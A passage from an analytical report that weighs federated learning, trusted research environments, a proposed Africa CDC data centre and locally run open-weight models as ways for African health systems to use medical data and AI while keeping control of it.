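| At random, so that every site had about 25% with malaria | 0.8852 | 0.8841 |
| By region, with malaria rates from 2.9% to 30.1% | 0.8659 | 0.8693 |
| By region, with 5% to 20% of each site's data missing | 0.8684 | 0.8725 |

With federated averaging, uneven malaria rates lowered the score by only 2.21% from the pooled result. FedProx, a variant that discourages each site from moving its parameters far from the shared model, did slightly better when the sites differed but needed 27% more rounds.

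The regional results are more worrying. The model missed about half of the malaria cases in Greater Accra, compared with about 18% overall. Only 2.9% of children in Greater Accra had malaria, so even a sample of 1,800 children there would include only about 52 cases, and chance may explain part of the gap.

Kovor and Osei propose weighting each site by one divided by its malaria rate, but they haven't tested this, and it could easily overcorrect. If Greater Accra shared a model with just one other region, where the rate was 30.1%, Greater Accra would get 91% of the weight. Lowering the alarm threshold in Greater Accra would be a simpler remedy to try first, since the study used the same threshold everywhere.

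The high scores depend heavily on invented data. The surveys didn't ask about chills, sweating, headache, body aches, nausea, appetite or recent travel, so Kovor and Osei used a computer to generate these seven of the model's 12 inputs. They used published symptom rates, but assigned symptoms partly according to each child's malaria test result. The model could therefore score well by detecting a pattern the researchers had put there. With only the five real inputs, it scored 0.34 to 0.37, not far above guessing.

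The invented symptoms also weaken the finding about uneven regions. Kovor and Osei suggest that the loss was small because malaria looks much the same in a child in Accra as in one in the far north. That may be true, but they assumed it in their simulation by generating symptoms with the same rule in every region. Real clinics would also differ in how they ask about symptoms and which ones they record.

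A simulation on survey data can't show whether hospitals would join, keep their computers connected or record symptoms reliably. A household survey also covers a different group of children from a clinic, which sees only those whose parents bring them in. Kovor and Osei acknowledge most of these limits and say the system isn't ready for use. Their study provides good evidence that the averaging works on a small model, but weak evidence that the model would diagnose malaria.

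### Federated learning across real African sites

*Real-world federated learning in radiology* points out that most research on federated learning takes place in simulations. A team at the University of Barcelona has gone further in two studies with African partners.

In *Democratizing AI in Africa*, Fabila, Campello and colleagues (2024) showed that the computers can be cheap. They trained a fetal ultrasound model on machines in Spain and on ordinary machines in Algeria, Ghana and Uganda that used no GPU. One of the Spanish machines was a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. In each round of training, every machine had to wait for the slowest one, the Raspberry Pi. It took about 27 minutes per round even with a lighter workload, so 20 rounds would take about nine hours.

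The federated model was nearly as accurate as one trained on pooled data. A model trained only on Ugandan images was right about only 39% of Spanish images. But all the images were already public, and the coordinating server was in Spain, so the study tested the equipment but didn't test whether hospitals would trust one another with private data.

The tuberculosis project was a harder test of federated learning. *Federated learning in low-resource settings* (Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues, 2025) describes work with centres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, The Gambia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda. The centres in Ghana and The Gambia had no suitable X-rays, so they used a public collection assembled by researchers in Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia.

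The team first estimated that a good model needed more than 600 images. Only the Nigerian centre had that many, with 1,726. Uganda had 507, and the other four centres with their own images had between 98 and 211. Nearly all the models trained on just one centre's images classified almost every patient the same way. The Nigerian model worked well on its own centre's patients, correctly identifying 90% of tuberculosis cases and 85% of healthy people. In Mozambique, it correctly identified 67% of tuberculosis cases and only 26% of healthy people.

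The federated model did better across the centres than the local models did, but the comparison has weaknesses. The team kept only a tenth of each centre's images for testing, which is about ten people in Senegal and 13 in Ethiopia. It also trained the federated model for 200 passes through the data and the local models for 100, and it didn't train a pooled model for comparison.

The practical problems are probably the study's most useful finding. Connections failed often, and Flower, the free software that linked the centres, couldn't always resume training after a break. Flower also had no built-in way to verify who was connecting, so an intruder might have joined the network. Hospital IT staff knew how to run billing and record systems but not AI software, and the staff the team trained might soon leave for other jobs. Some institutions didn't want to share even model updates because they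 feared losing control of their data.

Fabila and colleagues recommend software that installs itself and has simple menus, and a platform that lets some centres use a cloud or a central server instead. Automatic installation would help with the shortage of skills, but a hospital that distrusts the organiser would still need an agreement on who will own the model.

Federated learning doesn't necessarily save bandwidth either. The team's model has about 25 million parameters, which take up roughly 100 megabytes. A hospital that sends them back 20 times uploads two gigabytes, about as much as the Congolese centre would have uploaded by sending all 211 of its X-rays at ten megabytes each. *Multimodal medical diagnosis* describes district hospitals whose upload speeds are measured in kilobits per second. At 100 kilobits per second, a single update would take more than two hours. *Surviving the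 Edge* (2026) also identifies unreliable networks and sites that are often offline as major obstacles in Africa.

A hospital with few images should therefore choose federated learning for legal reasons or for lack of trust, not to save on its internet bill. If patients have agreed and the law permits it, sending anonymised images once to a partner's server is simpler.

### Trusted research environments

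A trusted research environment lets researchers analyse data where it is stored. Suppose a scientist in Nairobi wants to study X-rays held in The Gambia. Once a committee approves her application, she logs in to a server in The Gambia, where she can view the X-rays with patients' names removed and run her programs, but can't download or copy anything. A member of staff checks her results before she can take them out. The checker would approve the average age of 400 patients but refuse a table that shows one HIV case in a named village.

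The Gambia has something close to this. Global Health EDCTP3, a research funding partnership between European and African countries, describes a secure repository there called Health Data Research West Africa, with its own rules for governing and sharing data. A project called AFRICAI-RI is building on it to create a larger store of medical images. The data will remain in a secure local centre, and researchers will analyse them remotely from a central hub. The project's aims include AI tools for tuberculosis and pneumonia, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

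A continent-wide version is still being planned. About 50 people agreed to build a prototype at a workshop held with Africa CDC in Abuja in March 2026, according to EDCTP's *WANETAM holds High-Level Convening Workshop* (2026). The speakers favoured a federated platform, in which institutions share findings but keep control of their primary data. The participants also worked on a five-year plan to rely less on donors, which matters because a repository may have nobody left to check results once its grant ends.

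In federated learning, nobody sees all the records. Researchers who can look at the data have a big advantage, because they can find duplicate patients, mislabelled images and shortcuts such as the age gap in the Nigerian dementia scans. *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* also credits central stores with better quality control and faster access, but warns that they are often unworkable across several countries. One environment in each country, with common rules, might be a reasonable compromise.

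The host has to provide processors as well as storage, because researchers can't take the data to their own computers. It can own the processors or rent ones that it controls. It also needs people who can judge what is safe to release. That judgement is hardest for AI models, because nobody can tell by reading 25 million parameters whether a model has memorised a patient's data. Instead of releasing a finished model, the host can keep it inside the environment and let approved hospitals send it new cases.

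This checkpoint also gives the host bargaining power over trained models, which data storage laws generally don't cover. An environment's managers can refuse to release a model until the company that trained it agrees to supply it free to public clinics. In a federation, every participant receives the model during training, so the hospitals have to settle such terms before training starts.

A trusted research environment protects patients from researchers but not from the people who run it. If the health ministry holds the administrator's password, officials can still search for everyone with HIV. A university or an independent institute would be a safer host, as long as the ministry can't order it to hand over the records.

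### A continental data centre at Africa CDC

*Charting Africa's digital public health future* (Ngongo, Dereje and colleagues, 2026) calls for a data centre at Africa CDC's headquarters in Addis Ababa that can "host all the health-related data at a central level". Member states would be users, with access based on their role. All four people who wrote the proposal work at Africa CDC, including Jean Kaseya, its director-general.

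The proposal would also give every citizen a health identifier from birth, linking vaccinations, school enrolment and later medical and social records. It doesn't specify whether these individual records would go to the centre in Addis Ababa. If they did, the centre would hold intimate details about well over a billion people. If countries sent only totals and pathogen genomes, the project would be much smaller and less dangerous.

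The proposed common centre could quickly compare reports from neighbouring countries when an outbreak crosses borders. Countries too small to run a good data centre could share the cost of one. KFF's *Africa CDC* notes that the agency's new headquarters is to include a data centre anyway.

The main objection is that the centre would move control from states to a central body. A ministry that is only a "user" would need Africa CDC's permission to open its own country's data, much as Ghana's hospitals depended on whoever administered LHIMS. Malawi would be one of the 55 African Union members setting the rules, and a Malawian patient would have less influence over them than she has over her own ministry. Ngongo and colleagues call data sovereignty fundamental to Africa's future but don't discuss this objection. They seem to mean the continent's sovereignty, which can conflict with a country's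 own.

A single centre would also attract hackers and would depend on one country's power and internet. Ethiopia's government has shut down the internet several times. China financed and built Africa CDC's new headquarters, as it did the African Union's, so Africa CDC would be wise to choose its own network equipment and hold its own encryption keys.

The proposal also fits awkwardly with the federated approach of the African Union's draft framework. Africa CDC launched its Central Data Repository in January 2026, and its statement in allAfrica includes both centralised and federated ideas. Kaseya praised the repository as a "single, trusted foundation for public health intelligence", while Merawi Aragaw, who directs disease surveillance, said states would keep ownership through a federated model. The Global Fund hired an American non-profit institute to work out the costs and develop the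 prototype.

A promise of ownership is weak because a state can own records that it can't open. In SciDev.Net's *Q&A* (2025), an interviewer asked whether such data belong to Africa CDC, national governments or technology companies. Landry Dongmo Tsague of Africa CDC replied that the framework aims to guarantee "African ownership", but this doesn't settle whether the agency or a government would make decisions about the data.

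Ministries now have a second regional platform to supply with data. In August 2026 the World Health Organization launched a health data hub for 47 African countries, covering infectious diseases, maternal health, medicines and health workers (allAfrica, 2026). As with the first platform, governments are promised that they will keep control of their data. Unless the two platforms exchange data, the same overworked statisticians may have to report the same data twice.

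A country could get most of the benefits at little risk by sending totals and pathogen data, but no patient records, to Addis Ababa and keeping a complete copy at home. That would help with epidemics but do almost nothing for diagnostic AI.

### Running open-weight models on local machines

A clinic that has downloaded an open-weight model can ask it about a patient without sending anything abroad, and can keep doing so if an undersea cable breaks or a cloud company suspends the clinic's account.

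The main hardware requirement is enough memory to hold the parameters:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often compress models to four bits per parameter, which makes them slightly less accurate. The computer also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

| Parameters | Memory at four bits each | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
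| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation with a 48 GB GPU |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB GPUs |

A clinic can therefore run a small language model on a good laptop, though it will answer slowly without a GPU. A ministry that wants to run one of the largest models for the whole country needs a server that costs about $300,000, and the clinics need a working connection to it. The laptop is better for a rural clinic with poor internet, if the small model is good enough.

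The best open-weight models now score close to the best closed ones on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure how well a model handles a consultation in Kinyarwanda. Open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop are further behind. A ministry should test the exact version that its clinics will use, on questions from its own health workers.

Kakraba and colleagues include open-weight models in a plan for what they call cognitive sovereignty, meaning control over how AI reasons about health as well as over the data. They object that Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi sent patient data to OpenAI's servers. They also say the data helped train OpenAI's models, but they don't document this. If Penda ran an open-weight model on its own server, OpenAI wouldn't receive the data and so couldn't train on it. But Penda would have to employ people to maintain the server and show that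 the new model prevented as many errors as OpenAI's.

A country can use an open-weight model independently, but a developer in Beijing or Seattle has already chosen its training text, its languages and how it responds to dangerous questions. Developers seldom publish all their training data, so a health ministry usually can't find out how much of it came from African medicine. The ministry also can't rule out hidden flaws by testing, because nobody can try every question.

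Fine-tuning can teach the model local guidelines and improve its Dagbani, but most of the original design remains. The ministry also depends on the developer for better versions. If the company stops releasing its weights, clinics can keep using the model they have, but it will gradually become outdated. The ministry would still be much better off than Ghana was when Akamai suspended its servers, because it would have months or years to find a replacement.

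### Which premises each arrangement supports

| Arrangement | Premises it supports | Premises it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | African data can improve a model without leaving the hospital; many sites can manage with cheap computers | Usable records exist; the hospitals will share in the model's value; updates are safe |
| Trusted research environment | The host controls access and can bargain for benefits | Usable records exist; the host can afford processors and staff; the state won't misuse the data |
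| Shared data centre at Africa CDC | Countries can afford storage by sharing it | Each country keeps control; one large store is safe |
| Open-weight model on local machines | Clinics control how they use AI, at a bearable cost and without sending records away | The model works for local patients; the country gains value from its own data |

None of these arrangements creates usable records. *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* treats federated learning as a long-term goal for poorer countries because a hospital can't train a model on paper files. An open-weight model needs the fewest records, because a clinic can use it as soon as staff have tested it on local cases.

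For most imaging tasks, fine-tuning takes so few scans that a hospital may not need a partner. It could download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a gaming computer, without any scans or model updates leaving the building.

Federated learning is worth the effort when no single hospital has enough cases, as with rare diseases, and the law or a lack of trust prevents hospitals from pooling their data. Genetic risk scores need data from many African populations, and researchers have to check carefully how these populations differ. Trusted research environments in several countries, with the same codes and a shared approval process, would suit that work best. They could start with the research institutes that already hold good data.
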